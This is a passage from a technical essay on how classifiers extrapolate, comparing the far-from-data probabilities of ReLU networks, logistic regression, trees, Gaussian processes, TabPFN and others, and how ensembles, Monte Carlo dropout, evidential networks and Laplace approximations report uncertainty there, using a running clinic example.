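Their example matters for classification because true log-odds can also be quadratic. In the earlier example of two normal classes with standard deviations of 1.95 and 2.05, the log-odds of class 1 are 2.59 at x = 6 and are rising by 0.35 per unit of x. A network that continues in a straight line from there gives class 1 a probability above 0.9999999 at x = 50, where the true probability is 0.002. If the standard deviations were equal, the true log-odds would be linear and the network's near-certainty would be correct, at least by the truth standard.

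A finite number of regions guarantees only that the logits eventually become straight lines, so it also matters how soon the last region begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on several nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance, so the networks became almost linear as soon as they left the data. The researchers also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the slope along a ray approaches a final value that depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the slope and that value shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. The proof assumes extremely wide networks and squared loss, so it doesn't directly cover classifiers trained on log loss.

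Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study classifiers with one feature and two classes, where a network with r hidden units generates the labels without noise. They prove that an idealised form of gradient descent will, with high probability, find a network whose number of linear regions is at most proportional to r, even if it has more than r hidden units. Training therefore tends to leave few unnecessary bends between these regions, but the result doesn't rule out a bend beyond the data.

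Such a bend can be left over from the random weights at the start of training. Suppose the clinic's network has a third unit, max(0, x − 30), which adds 0.5 times its output to the logit for ill. The unit is off for every training patient, so the log loss has no gradient that would change it. Beyond 30, the slope of the logit difference is 0.3 instead of −0.2. At 100 the difference is 18 instead of −17, so the predicted probability of illness is close to 1 instead of close to 0. The training data can't rule out such a reversal, but the trend at the edge of the data usually decides which class wins, and the almost perfectly straight lines that Xu and colleagues observed suggest that leftover bends have little effect in practice.

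### When only some features grow

The original theorem covers inputs whose features are all multiplied by the same factor. In practice, often only some features leave the training range. For example, a feature that records time may move past that range while a patient's other measurements stay within it.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a version for a single growing feature. The input moves parallel to that feature's axis and, by the same convexity argument, eventually stays in one region. They assume that the region's table of slopes contains no zeros and that no two classes have the same slope for the growing feature. This assumption fails if a boundary between classes runs parallel to that feature's axis, because moving along the boundary doesn't favour either class. On an artificial dataset with two features, the table contained a zero for about 6% of the points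 they plotted, all in one outer region. Their result helps explain why most of the intensive-care models described earlier were less uncertain about the corrupted records.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extend the theorem to any group of growing features. They predict the stage of the disease from a brain scan and the date, and ask what happens when only the date moves away from the training period. For a fixed scan, its contribution to each unit in the first layer is constant:

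input to the unit = (weight × date) + (weights × scan features + constant)

We can treat everything in the second pair of brackets as a new constant. The result is a smaller ReLU network whose only input is the date, and the original theorem applies to it.

The extension needs a slightly stronger condition than the one they state. They require the rows of slopes to differ, but a network that ignores the date can meet that condition if its rows differ in the columns for the scan, and its confidence would be the same in every year. The rows must differ in the columns for the growing features, as Ulmer and Cinà require for a single feature. A trained network that uses the date will rarely violate this stronger condition.

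Hoffmann and Klein tested how soon the effect appears. In a simulation with ten disease stages, they trained a network on data from April 2019 to June 2020 and tested it up to about four and a half years outside this period. The network also received each simulated patient's earlier records. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and its ECE outside the period was 0.64. They report that, far from the training period, the network puts nearly all probability on a single stage. However, average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so average confidence outside the period was no higher than 0.78. The network was badly overconfident, but many of its predictions were well short of certainty.

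Hoffmann and Klein also used data from real patients at three disease stages, with training data from 2005 to 2008. For a network that saw only the current scan and date, the ECE was 0.10 within the training period, 0.52 on 92 observations from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on 11 observations from 2023 to 2025. On those 11, the average log loss was 1.67. A single wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.999 adds at least 0.63 to this average, so at most two of the 11 predictions can have been that confident and wrong. These results show severe overconfidence 8 to 17 years after training ended, but not how much of it comes from the date alone, because the patients had also aged by many years and their scans had probably changed. Hoffmann and Klein argue that the theorem's limit already applies a few years after the training period, but their figures support only a weaker claim.

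### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns features that can grow without bound. Elapsed time and many laboratory values nearly meet this condition, at least if we include data-entry errors. Pixel brightness has a fixed maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Ulmer and Cinà note that it also doesn't cover categorical features, such as blood type, for which limits aren't defined.

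The theorem also doesn't give the distance at which confidence gets close to 1. That distance depends on the slopes, and therefore on the direction. In the example with two features, if we ignore the constant, confidence reaches 0.999 after 23 units along the x1 axis and after about 1,200 units along the ray through (2, 2.9). When Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor, the median factor needed for a confidence of 0.999 ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 across networks trained on four image datasets.

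Other network designs can avoid the effect. Sigmoid hidden units level off for extreme inputs, and so did the output of a sigmoid network in the x² experiment of Rocha and colleagues. Radial-basis networks, whose units respond only near chosen points, return to nearly equal class probabilities far from those points. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation also prevents the logits from growing without limit, because it rescales the internal values of each input to a standard size. Batch normalisation doesn't, because it limits the logits on the training data but not on inputs arbitrarily far away. Limiting the logits doesn't guarantee low confidence, though, since a logit difference of 10 still gives a confidence of 0.99995.

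## How other classifiers extrapolate

The ray argument that Hein and colleagues used for ReLU networks, in which the input is α × u for a fixed direction u and α grows, also works for other classifiers. Depending on the classifier's formula, the predicted probability tends to 0 or 1, settles at some value in between, or returns to a default. Whether that limit matches the true probability depends on how fast the class densities fall off.

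### Logistic regression

The logit of a logistic regression is a constant b plus a weighted sum of the features, w · x. Along the ray it equals b + α × (w · u), which is linear in α, like the logit of a ReLU network in its last region. The probability therefore tends to 1 or 0 in almost every direction. The clinic's rule is a logistic regression with one feature, b = 0 and w = 0.0693.

This limit is correct for two normal classes with equal covariance, meaning that the features vary and correlate in the same way within both classes. As in the earlier case with one feature, the squared terms cancel, which leaves

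log-odds(x) = ln(π1 ÷ π0) + (x − m) · Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0)

where π1 and π0 are the class shares, m is the midpoint between the class means μ1 and μ0, and Σ is the common covariance matrix. Suppose the classes are equally common, the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both features have a standard deviation of 2 and no correlation. The log-odds are then 0.5 × x1. At (40, 0) they equal 20, so near-certainty is right. At (0, 40) they are zero, and a correctly fitted logistic regression gives 0.5 there as well.

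If the true log-odds are linear, a moderate error in the fitted slope has little effect on probabilities far from the training data. With a true slope of 0.10 and a fitted slope of 0.07, the true probability at x = 20 is 0.88 and the fitted probability is 0.80. At x = 100, both exceed 0.999.

Log-odds can also be linear when the classes aren't normal, as with two gamma distributions that have the same shape but different scales. In the gamma-distributed data of Grefsrud and colleagues the shapes differ, and the log-odds of the narrower class at distance r from the centre are 2 × ln(r) − r ÷ 3 − 0.575. The logarithm grows slowly, so the linear term dominates at large distances. A logistic regression with r as its feature would correctly give the wider class a probability approaching 1 as r increases.

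### Networks with bounded units

A tanh unit has an S-shaped response that levels off at −1 and 1. On the ray, a unit in the first hidden layer outputs tanh(α × (w · u) + b), which tends to 1 if w · u is positive, tends to −1 if it is negative, and stays constant if it is zero. Later layers depend only on the first layer's outputs, so every logit also approaches a constant. Two directions have the same limiting logits if w · u has the same sign in both for every first-layer unit. With one feature, each logit has two limits, one for each side.

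For the clinic, a tanh network might compute the logit difference 0.91 × tanh(x ÷ 10) for a reading x. Its probability of illness is 0.67 at a reading of 10 and levels off at 0.71 as the reading grows. This is close to the truth if the true odds of illness level off at two to one. Odds level off when both class densities fall as the same power of distance. The density of a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance from its centre. If the readings of both classes follow Cauchy distributions centred on 0, with scale 2 for the ill and 1 for the healthy, the true probability of illness is 0.66 at 10 and 0.67 at 100.

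However, bounded units don't guarantee a moderate limit. Suppose another network computes 9.7 × tanh(x ÷ 140). Its probabilities differ from those of the first network by less than 0.02 for readings between −10 and 10. At a reading of 100 it gives a probability of 0.997, and its limit is 0.9999. The limit depends on the output weights, and with data from the bulk it is hard to distinguish a small curve that has almost levelled off from the start of a much larger one.

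### Trees and nearest neighbours

A decision tree uses thresholds, such as a reading above or below 8, to divide the inputs into regions called leaves. It gives each input the class shares among the training cases in its leaf. The outermost leaves extend without limit, so if the clinic's last threshold is 8, the tree gives a reading of 100 the same probability as a reading of 9. That probability is the share of ill patients among the training patients with readings between 8 and 10. With several features, the signs of u's components determine which outer leaf the ray ends in.

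A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random sample of the patients drawn with replacement, so its probability is also constant beyond the last threshold. That constant can depend on very few patients. In a large training set, each patient is missing from about 37% of the samples. If there is only one feature and the trees grow until every leaf contains a single class, the outermost leaf takes the class of the highest reading in the sample. The patient with the highest reading overall therefore sets the class of that leaf in 63% of the trees, the second highest in 23% and the third highest in 9%. If the highest reading belongs to a healthy patient and the next several to ill ones, the forest's probability of illness at 100 is 0.37. If the top five patients are all ill, it is above 0.99. When two thirds of such patients are ill, this happens in 13% of training sets. A minimum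 leaf size makes the forest's probability less erratic.

Boosted trees add up scores from many small trees and pass the total through a sigmoid. Beyond the last threshold the total is constant, but it can be large. If all patients in the outermost leaf are ill, each new tree can raise the total, so after many trees the predicted probability there can be close to 1.

The same flatness limits trees that predict numbers. The *TabularMath* benchmark (2026) includes targets beyond the training range. Tree ensembles could not predict values above the largest training target, and at most 0.2% of their predictions for these out-of-range targets were correct.

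A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the class shares among the k training inputs closest to x. For a direction u of length 1, the squared distance from α × u to a training input x_i is

α² − 2α × (u · x_i) + |x_i|²

The first term is the same for every training input, and for large α the second outweighs the third. So the nearest neighbours are eventually the k training inputs that lie farthest in the direction of the ray, and their vote stops changing. Giving closer neighbours more weight doesn't prevent this, because the ratios between their distances approach 1. With k = 20, the clinic would get a probability of about 0.67 at 100, give or take 0.1 for chance, while with k = 1 it would get 0 or 1.

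The blog post *High on Probability, Low on Confidence* (2019) demonstrates the effect with a distance-weighted 20-nearest-neighbour classifier and 1,000 points in two dimensions. The classifier gives probabilities above 0.9 over a larger area than the data occupy.

Trees and nearest neighbours give accurate probabilities far from the training data when the true odds stay constant beyond the edge of the data and there are enough cases at the edge to estimate them. They give even odds, which would indicate ignorance, only if the classes happen to be evenly mixed at the edge.

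### Radial-basis networks

Each unit in a radial-basis network outputs e^(−γ × squared distance from its centre), which is 1 at the centre and falls rapidly towards 0 with distance, faster for larger γ. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, every training input is a centre, and each class's logit is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Far from all the centres, every logit is close to 0, so the K classes get nearly equal probabilities.

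Their Theorem 3.2 gives a sufficient distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all units, and let A be the largest of these sums. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1 ÷ γ) × ln(A ÷ ln(1 + K × ε))

This holds because no unit outputs more than e^(−γr²), so no two logits differ by more than A × e^(−γr²). The condition keeps that difference to at most ln(1 + K × ε), and the softmax then gives probabilities within ε of 1/K.

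For two classes with γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.05, the inner logarithm is ln(1.1) = 0.0953. Then ln(10 ÷ 0.0953) = 4.65, and the required distance is the square root of this, about 2.2. Beyond 2.2 units from every training point, both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The true range is narrower, 0.476 to 0.524, because the last step of the proof uses a loose bound. Multiplying A by 100 increases the distance only to 3.0, while dividing γ by 100 multiplies the distance by ten.

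The formula in the theorem has no constant term. If the developer adds a constant to each logit, the probabilities return to the softmax of those constants. If each constant is the logarithm of that class's share, the probabilities return to the class shares, such as the 13% risk of death in the intensive-care data.

Equal probabilities satisfy the ignorance standard. They also satisfy the truth standard for some distributions, such as two equally common Cauchy classes with the same scale but different centres, whose odds return to even far from the centres. For two normal classes with equal covariance, equal probabilities are wrong by almost 0.5 in nearly every direction.

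### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The developer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together, and Bayesian inference then updates the distribution with the training data. For numerical targets y with noise variance σ², D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give the standard result for a prior mean of zero:

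mean(x) = k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

Here X is the set of training inputs, K contains the kernel values between them, and I is the identity matrix. In classification, the function is the logit difference, and the developer needs an approximation because the labels aren't normally distributed. In the usual approximations, the mean is still k(x, X) times a fixed list of numbers, so the kernel determines the limits.

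The radial-basis kernel is e^(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length scale. It equals 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three. Far from the training data, k(x, X) approaches zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to its prior value. Averaging the sigmoid over a normal distribution centred on zero gives a probability of exactly 0.5. A developer can change this default by choosing a different prior mean.

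With a linear kernel, σ_b² + σ_w² × (x · x′) ÷ (number of features), the covariance with the training inputs grows along the ray instead of vanishing. This kernel describes a linear logit whose constant and slope are uncertain. Far enough out, a positive slope gives a probability near 1 and a negative slope gives one near 0, so the averaged probability tends to the probability that the slope is positive. If the posterior for the clinic's slope has mean 0.07 and standard deviation 0.035, the limit is 0.977. If the standard deviation is 0.007, the limit is practically 1, which is correct if the true log-odds are linear.

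D'Angelo and Henning also give the kernel for an infinitely wide ReLU network, which behaves as a Gaussian process if its weights have suitable priors. With one hidden layer, the covariance with the training inputs and the prior standard deviation both eventually grow in proportion to distance. So the mean and standard deviation of the logit normally grow together, and the averaged probability approaches a constant that need not be close to 0.5.

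Choosing a kernel for a Gaussian process therefore also means choosing how it extrapolates. Data from the bulk can favour one kernel over another, but a radial-basis kernel with a very long length scale can fit nearly straight log-odds about as well as a linear kernel, even though the two have different limits far from the data.

### Bayesian inference and uncertainty away from the data

D'Angelo and Henning argue that Bayesian inference doesn't ensure uncertainty wherever data are missing, though people often expect it to. In their thought experiment, a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere, and g generates data in a limited region. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty remains inside or outside the region.

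For the clinic, g could be the rule that the odds of illness double every 10 units and h the rule that they halve. These rules differ everywhere except at 0, so data from a few hundred patients would normally rule out h and leave g as the only candidate, even at 100. If h is instead the earlier rival rule, which gives 0.67 at 100, the training data can't distinguish it from g. If both rules start with a probability of one half, both keep it, and the averaged probability of illness at 100 is 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The inference is the same in both cases, but uncertainty remains far from the data only if the prior includes functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

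D'Angelo and Henning then tested which priors have this property. They calculated the exact Gaussian-process uncertainty for a small dataset with two clusters, treating it as a regression problem, and compared it with the uncertainty of finite networks. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay.

A better prior can correct this fault in Bayesian methods, as the good behaviour of the radial-basis kernel suggests, but such a prior is hard to specify for a neural network. D'Angelo and Henning found that they could build the desired behaviour into the weights only for a region chosen in advance, which doesn't help with inputs nobody anticipated. They also argue that prior knowledge that improves predictions on ordinary inputs can remove uncertainty elsewhere. For instance, if the clinic assumes linear log-odds, it needs fewer patients to estimate the slope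 but excludes the rival rule.

Another answer is that certainty outside the data is no defect if g really holds there, which is correct by the truth standard. But D'Angelo and Henning regard the true conditional probability as defined only where inputs can occur, so on their view the model has no truth to match outside that region. Their argument is strongest against using Bayesian uncertainty to detect strange inputs. It is less relevant to whether the probabilities themselves are wrong.

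### Models of the class densities

Some classifiers estimate a density for each class and combine them with Bayes' formula. Far from the training data, their predicted probabilities depend on the ratio of the assumed tails. With normal distributions, the probability of the class with the larger fitted standard deviation approaches 1, as shown earlier. With several features, the favored class can depend on the direction, since a class may be wider along one feature and narrower along another.

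Sampling error can reverse which class gets the higher probability in the tails. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1.95 and 2.05, a training set with 500 cases per class gives the larger estimate to the wrong class about 13% of the time. The fitted model then assigns the wrong class a probability near 1 far out on both sides, although its probabilities in the bulk are almost correct. If the true standard deviations are equal, chance alone determines which class gets the higher probability in the tails. Linear discriminant analysis avoids this by fitting one covariance matrix to both classes, which makes the log-odds linear, as in logistic regression.

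A classifier that assumes heavier tails approaches certainty more slowly or not at all. With two Cauchy distributions, the odds level off. Student t distributions also have tails that fall as a power of distance, but with two of them the classifier slowly approaches certainty in the class with fewer degrees of freedom. For 3 and 4 degrees of freedom, the odds double each time the distance doubles, once the input is far enough out. With two normal distributions that have unequal standard deviations, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the *logarithm* of the odds.

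Kernel density estimation doesn't assume a single shape for the whole class. It places a small bump on each training input and averages the bumps within each class. If the bumps are normal curves with the same width h, the outermost input of each class dominates its density far out. Let the highest reading be 10 among the healthy and 9.8 among the ill, with h = 1. At 100 the log-odds of being healthy are about

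(10 − 9.8) × (2 × 100 − 10 − 9.8) ÷ 2 = 18

so the classifier is certain that the patient is healthy because of one reading. A radial-basis network uses the same kind of bumps but adds them up in the logits, where they fade to nothing. Density estimation takes their ratio, which can grow without limit even as both densities vanish.

### Tabular foundation models

The models so far are fitted to one dataset at a time. TabPFN, a network for tables of data, has fixed weights and reads the training set as context, much as a language model reads a prompt. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain that its developers trained it on about 130 million synthetic datasets. In each, the network received one part with labels and learned to predict the labels of the rest. In effect, it approximates a Bayesian average:

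P(class | x, data) = average of P(class | x, process) over possible data-generating processes, weighted by their probability given the data

No simple formula gives the limit of TabPFN's probabilities along a ray. Its predictions far from the training data depend on the synthetic processes used to train the network and on how well it learned the average over them for remote inputs. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that the labelled examples and queries in each synthetic dataset come from the same distribution. They warn that models such as TabPFN and the similar TabICL can therefore fail without any sign when new data differ from the context. Their experiments, on 14 datasets, test an alarm for harmful shifts and don't measure probabilities at increasing distances.

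On ordinary test data, these models are well calibrated. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) compared seven of them with conventional classifiers on features extracted by other networks. The best two had an ECE of 0.019, about half that of the best conventional method (0.037). For the reasons given earlier, these results don't show how well the models are calibrated far from the training data.

Most tests outside the training range involve numerical targets. Zhang and colleagues gave TabPFN version 2 either 11 or 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, then requested predictions at inputs from −4.5 to 4.5. They tested four functions, with 100 datasets for each. Outside the training range, TabPFN's predictions stayed near the last observed value, while those of a Gaussian process quickly returned to its prior mean of zero.

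They also measured how often the 95% prediction intervals contained new observations outside the range. With 31 points, coverage for a straight line was 98% for TabPFN and 72% for the Gaussian process, while for a quadratic curve it was 68% for TabPFN and 8% for the Gaussian process. TabPFN's intervals for the line were 15 times wider outside the range than inside, so its uncertainty did increase where there was no data, though not enough for the curve. None of these figures is a class probability. In their classification experiments, the researchers drew the test inputs from the training distribution and scored only the predicted class.

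Later versions of TabPFN may extrapolate differently. In *TabularMath*, the predictions of TabPFN 2.5 followed targets beyond the training range and explained a median of 76% of their variance, compared with 99.9% on a random split, but only 7.8% of its answers were correct. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) found that such models could fill in a damped oscillation between sampled points but could not continue it beyond them. It is therefore uncertain whether a TabPFN classifier would hold its last probability or continue a trend towards certainty. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes TabPFN's uncertainty as closely tied to its designed prior, which a user can't change as easily as the kernel of a Gaussian process.

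The existing classification tests use different populations rather than distant inputs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three datasets, although two models were too demanding to run on the largest. One shifted test set, for example, contained voters from the southern United States, while the training data came from the other regions. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The reported drops ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, though some models did slightly better on shifted data. Because this measure depends only on ranking, a model that outputs 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same score as one that outputs 0.999 and 0.001 for the same cases, so the results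 can't show whether a model is overconfident.

One small study, *TabPFN Extensions for Interpretable Geotechnical Modelling* (2026), does show class probabilities. It used TabPFN to distinguish clay from sand by two soil measurements, with 16 training samples. In two corners of the plot, far from both classes, the probability moved towards 0.5. This is encouraging by the ignorance standard, but the evidence is weak because each corner combines a high value of one measurement with a low value of the other. The boundary between the classes therefore probably runs towards both corners, and logistic regression could give about 0.5 there too. A better test, which none of these studies includes, would place inputs far beyond the sand samples, on the side away from the clay, and compare the output with a known true probability.

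### Limits by family

The last column of the table applies the truth standard.

| Family | Probability far along a ray | When the limit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis | 0 or 1 in almost every direction | Linear true log-odds, as for two normal classes with equal covariance |
| Networks with tanh units | A constant that depends on the direction | True odds level off at the same value |
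| Trees, forests, boosted trees | The value of the outermost leaves | True odds stay constant beyond the last threshold |
| Nearest neighbours | The vote of the k outermost training inputs | True odds stay constant beyond the data, and k is large enough |
| Radial-basis network without constant terms | 1/K for each of K classes | True odds return to even |
| Gaussian process, radial-basis kernel, prior mean zero | 0.5 with two classes | True odds return to even |
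| Gaussian process, linear kernel | The probability that the slope is positive | Linear true log-odds and a well-determined slope |
| Separate normal density for each class | Certainty of the class with the larger fitted spread in that direction | Both tails are normal, and that class really has the larger spread |
| Kernel density estimates with equal widths | Certainty of the class with the outermost training input | That class really dominates far out |
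| TabPFN and similar models | No known limit | Depends on the synthetic datasets used in training |

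## What ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks report far from the data

A single network gives a probability but doesn't show how much that probability might change if the network were retrained. Several methods therefore produce many predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ, in the hope that they differ more where training data are missing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) separates how these methods produce the predictions from how they summarise them in one number.

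One summary is the standard deviation of the predictions. Another is the entropy of the average prediction, which with two classes rises from 0 bits at a probability of 0 or 1 to 1 bit at 0.5. Entropy can't distinguish a fair coin from a lack of knowledge, so many researchers use mutual information instead:

mutual information = entropy(average prediction) − average entropy of the individual predictions

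If ten networks all give 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction and the average entropy of their individual predictions are both 1 bit, so the mutual information, which is the difference between them, is zero. If five give 0.01 and five give 0.99, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit but the average entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Manchingal (2025) complains in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that researchers tend to report mutual information for Bayesian networks and variance for ensembles, which makes the methods hard to compare. For ReLU networks far from the data, though, these measures all depend on the same quantity.

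### Ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this method as an easier alternative to Bayesian networks because it needs few changes to ordinary training.

Far enough along almost any ray, each member gives a probability of illness close to 0 or 1. Let p be the share of members whose probability tends to 1. The average prediction then tends to p. The average of the squared predictions also tends to p, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The variance is therefore p − p², and

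spread = √(p × (1 − p))

The entropy of each member's prediction tends to zero, so the mutual information tends to the entropy of their averaged prediction. In that limit, if five of ten members favour illness, the ensemble gives a probability of 0.5, with a spread of 0.5 and a mutual information of 1 bit. If nine favour it, the probability is 0.9, the spread 0.30 and the mutual information 0.47 bits. If all ten do, the probability is 1 and the spread and mutual information are both zero.

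The next table shows the predictions of two ensembles for readings from 10, the clinic's highest, upwards. At 10, all members give a probability of 0.67. In each ensemble, the log-odds of nine members rise by 0.07 per unit. The tenth member's log-odds fall by 0.03 per unit in one ensemble and rise by 0.03 in the other.

| Reading | Average, tenth member falling | Spread | Average, tenth member rising | Spread |
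|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.996 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.30 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

The members of the second ensemble also differ in their slopes, but this barely affects their softmax probabilities once they are all close to 1. The spread of these probabilities peaks somewhere beyond the data and then shrinks to zero. A developer who checks only points just outside the training range would wrongly conclude that the spread keeps growing.

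Members often extrapolate in the same direction because they train on the same patients. Suppose that 42 of the clinic's 50 patients with readings from 6 to 8 are ill, but only 38 of the 50 with readings from 8 to 10. Such a decline can arise by chance, but if every member continues it, the ensemble predicts with certainty that a patient with a reading of 100 is healthy. If each member instead trained on its own random sample of the patients, drawn with replacement, the illness rate would rise instead of fall between the two ranges in about one sample in six. The ensemble would then give a probability of illness of about 0.17, with a spread of 0.37.

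A small ensemble can also miss disagreement. If one training run in ten produces a network that disagrees with the rest, all the members of a ten-network ensemble will agree 35% of the time. Even with thousands of members, p would only measure how often the training procedure produces a rising trend, which has no fixed relation to the share of patients who are ill.

Ulmer and Cinà proved a general version of this result for ensembles and for dropout. If every member meets their condition on the slopes, the highest average probability, the variance, the entropy and the mutual information all approach fixed values as one feature grows. They leave open how those values depend on the diversity of the members. With two classes, the formula above shows that the values depend only on the members' disagreement about the direction.

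Their plots for two crescent-shaped classes are consistent with this. An ordinary ensemble had large open-ended regions of constant certainty. These regions were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. In Monte Carlo dropout, the developer leaves it on after training, runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, and treats the outputs as if they came from an ensemble. Each run uses a sub-network of ReLU units, so the formula for the spread still applies, with p as the share of runs that predict illness.

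The clinic's network has two hidden units, and its log-odds of illness are 0.3 × h1 − 0.5 × h2. Suppose each unit has a 20% chance of being off. The outcomes at very high readings are as follows.

| Units on | Chance | Probability of illness far out |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.64 | 0 |
| only h1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| only h2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| neither | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.18 and the spread 0.37, so dropout does warn of uncertainty here. If the network instead splits h1 evenly into 100 identical units and h2 into another 100, the full network computes the same function, but the random omissions mostly cancel. The slope of a sub-network's log-odds then has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of only 0.03. A positive slope would be about seven standard deviations from the mean, so nearly every run gives a probability close to 1 that the patient is healthy. Dropout therefore reports less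 model uncertainty for the larger network, although the data and the fitted function haven't changed.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, observed the same pattern in real networks. They argue that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should fall when the training set grows and rise when the model becomes more flexible, since a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways. They tested ensembles, dropout and evidential networks (explained two parts later in this section). For every method and every amount of data, larger models had lower average mutual information on the test set, when it should have been higher. More training data usually reduced it, as it should, but there were some clear exceptions.

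### Conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues attribute these failures to poor approximations to Bayesian inference, not to mutual information itself. They reason that uncertainty must be highest when there are no data, which depends on the prior or an equivalent term in the loss. They propose conflictual loss, which encourages disagreement within an ensemble by adding a term to its training loss. In their experiments, it restored both properties without worsening accuracy or calibration.

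Those are averages over test sets, though, and disagreement in the bulk may not continue outside it. Suppose the clinic, where the true odds of illness double every 10 units, trains half of its networks to favour illness and the other half to favour health. It does this by adding to each patient's loss 0.05 times the log loss the network would have if the patient belonged to the favoured class. At a reading of 10, the best outputs for the two halves are then 0.68 and 0.63 instead of 0.67. Both outputs rise with the reading because illness becomes more common. If the networks' log-odds continue in a straight line from there, the outputs at a reading of 100 are 0.999 and 0.998, and the disagreement has almost gone.

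The term can help far from the data only if it changes the direction in which members extrapolate, and a small push on training inputs may not do that. In 2025, Grefsrud and colleagues compared a conflictual ensemble with an ordinary ensemble, dropout and an evidential network. None of the four gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the absence of data. They used only three artificial datasets and warn against generalising from the results.

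### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates its own uncertainty in a single run. For each class it outputs a non-negative amount of evidence, which it treats like a number of observed cases. With several classes these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, and with two classes this is the Beta distribution from the earlier discussion of counting. If the evidence for illness is s, the total is N, and the prior counts one case of each class, the mean is (s + 1) ÷ (N + 2), as before, and

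variance = mean × (1 − mean) ÷ (N + 3)

When N is a real count of patients, it falls to zero where there are none, and the uncertainty rises. In an evidential network, N is an output of the network, and nothing forces it to fall. If all units are ReLUs, including the output, then beyond the last bend the evidence for a class grows in proportion to distance, stays constant or drops to zero. The table gives the mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation for three possible networks.

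| Evidence at reading x | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x for each class | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.50 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.016) |
| x for ill, none for healthy | 0.92 (0.08) | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.999 (0.001) |
| 10 − 0.5x for each class, never below zero | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.50 (0.29) |

Only the last network behaves as intended. The first gives even odds at every reading, but with too little uncertainty far from the data. At a reading of 1,000, it reports a standard deviation of 0.016, as if the clinic had examined a thousand such patients and found half of them ill. The mean makes little difference, because mean × (1 − mean) is never more than 0.25, so the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 ÷ √(N + 3). The reported uncertainty therefore goes to zero whenever total evidence grows without limit.

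Far from the data, an ensemble of ReLU networks can't report a probability of 0.5 with certainty, as an evidential network can. If the ensemble's average tends to 0.5 because half of its members give 0 and half give 1, its spread also tends to 0.5, the highest possible value. Users therefore can't interpret the two methods' outputs in the same way, and an evidential network's probability alone doesn't reliably warn them that an input is far from the data.

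More training may not solve the problem. Fellaji and colleagues cite a proof that minimising this kind of loss in the usual way doesn't ensure well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. The training labels give the class of each example but no correct value for N.

### Gaussian approximations over the weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Calculating the exact distribution usually takes too much computation, so developers often approximate it with a normal distribution. The Laplace approximation centres this distribution on the weights of a trained network and takes its covariance from the curvature of the loss. If a small change in a weight makes the loss much worse, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. A version that needs less computation does this only for the last layer and treats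 the rest of the network as fixed.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked out what this does to confidence at a distance when there are two classes. At a given input, uncertain weights make the logit difference uncertain too. Let m be its mean and v its variance. The predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid over a normal distribution with that mean and variance, which has no exact formula. But the sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative normal curve Φ:

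sigmoid(a) ≈ Φ(a × √(π ÷ 8))

The average of Φ over a normal distribution does have an exact formula, which here gives Φ(m ÷ √(8/π + v)). Turning this back into a sigmoid gives

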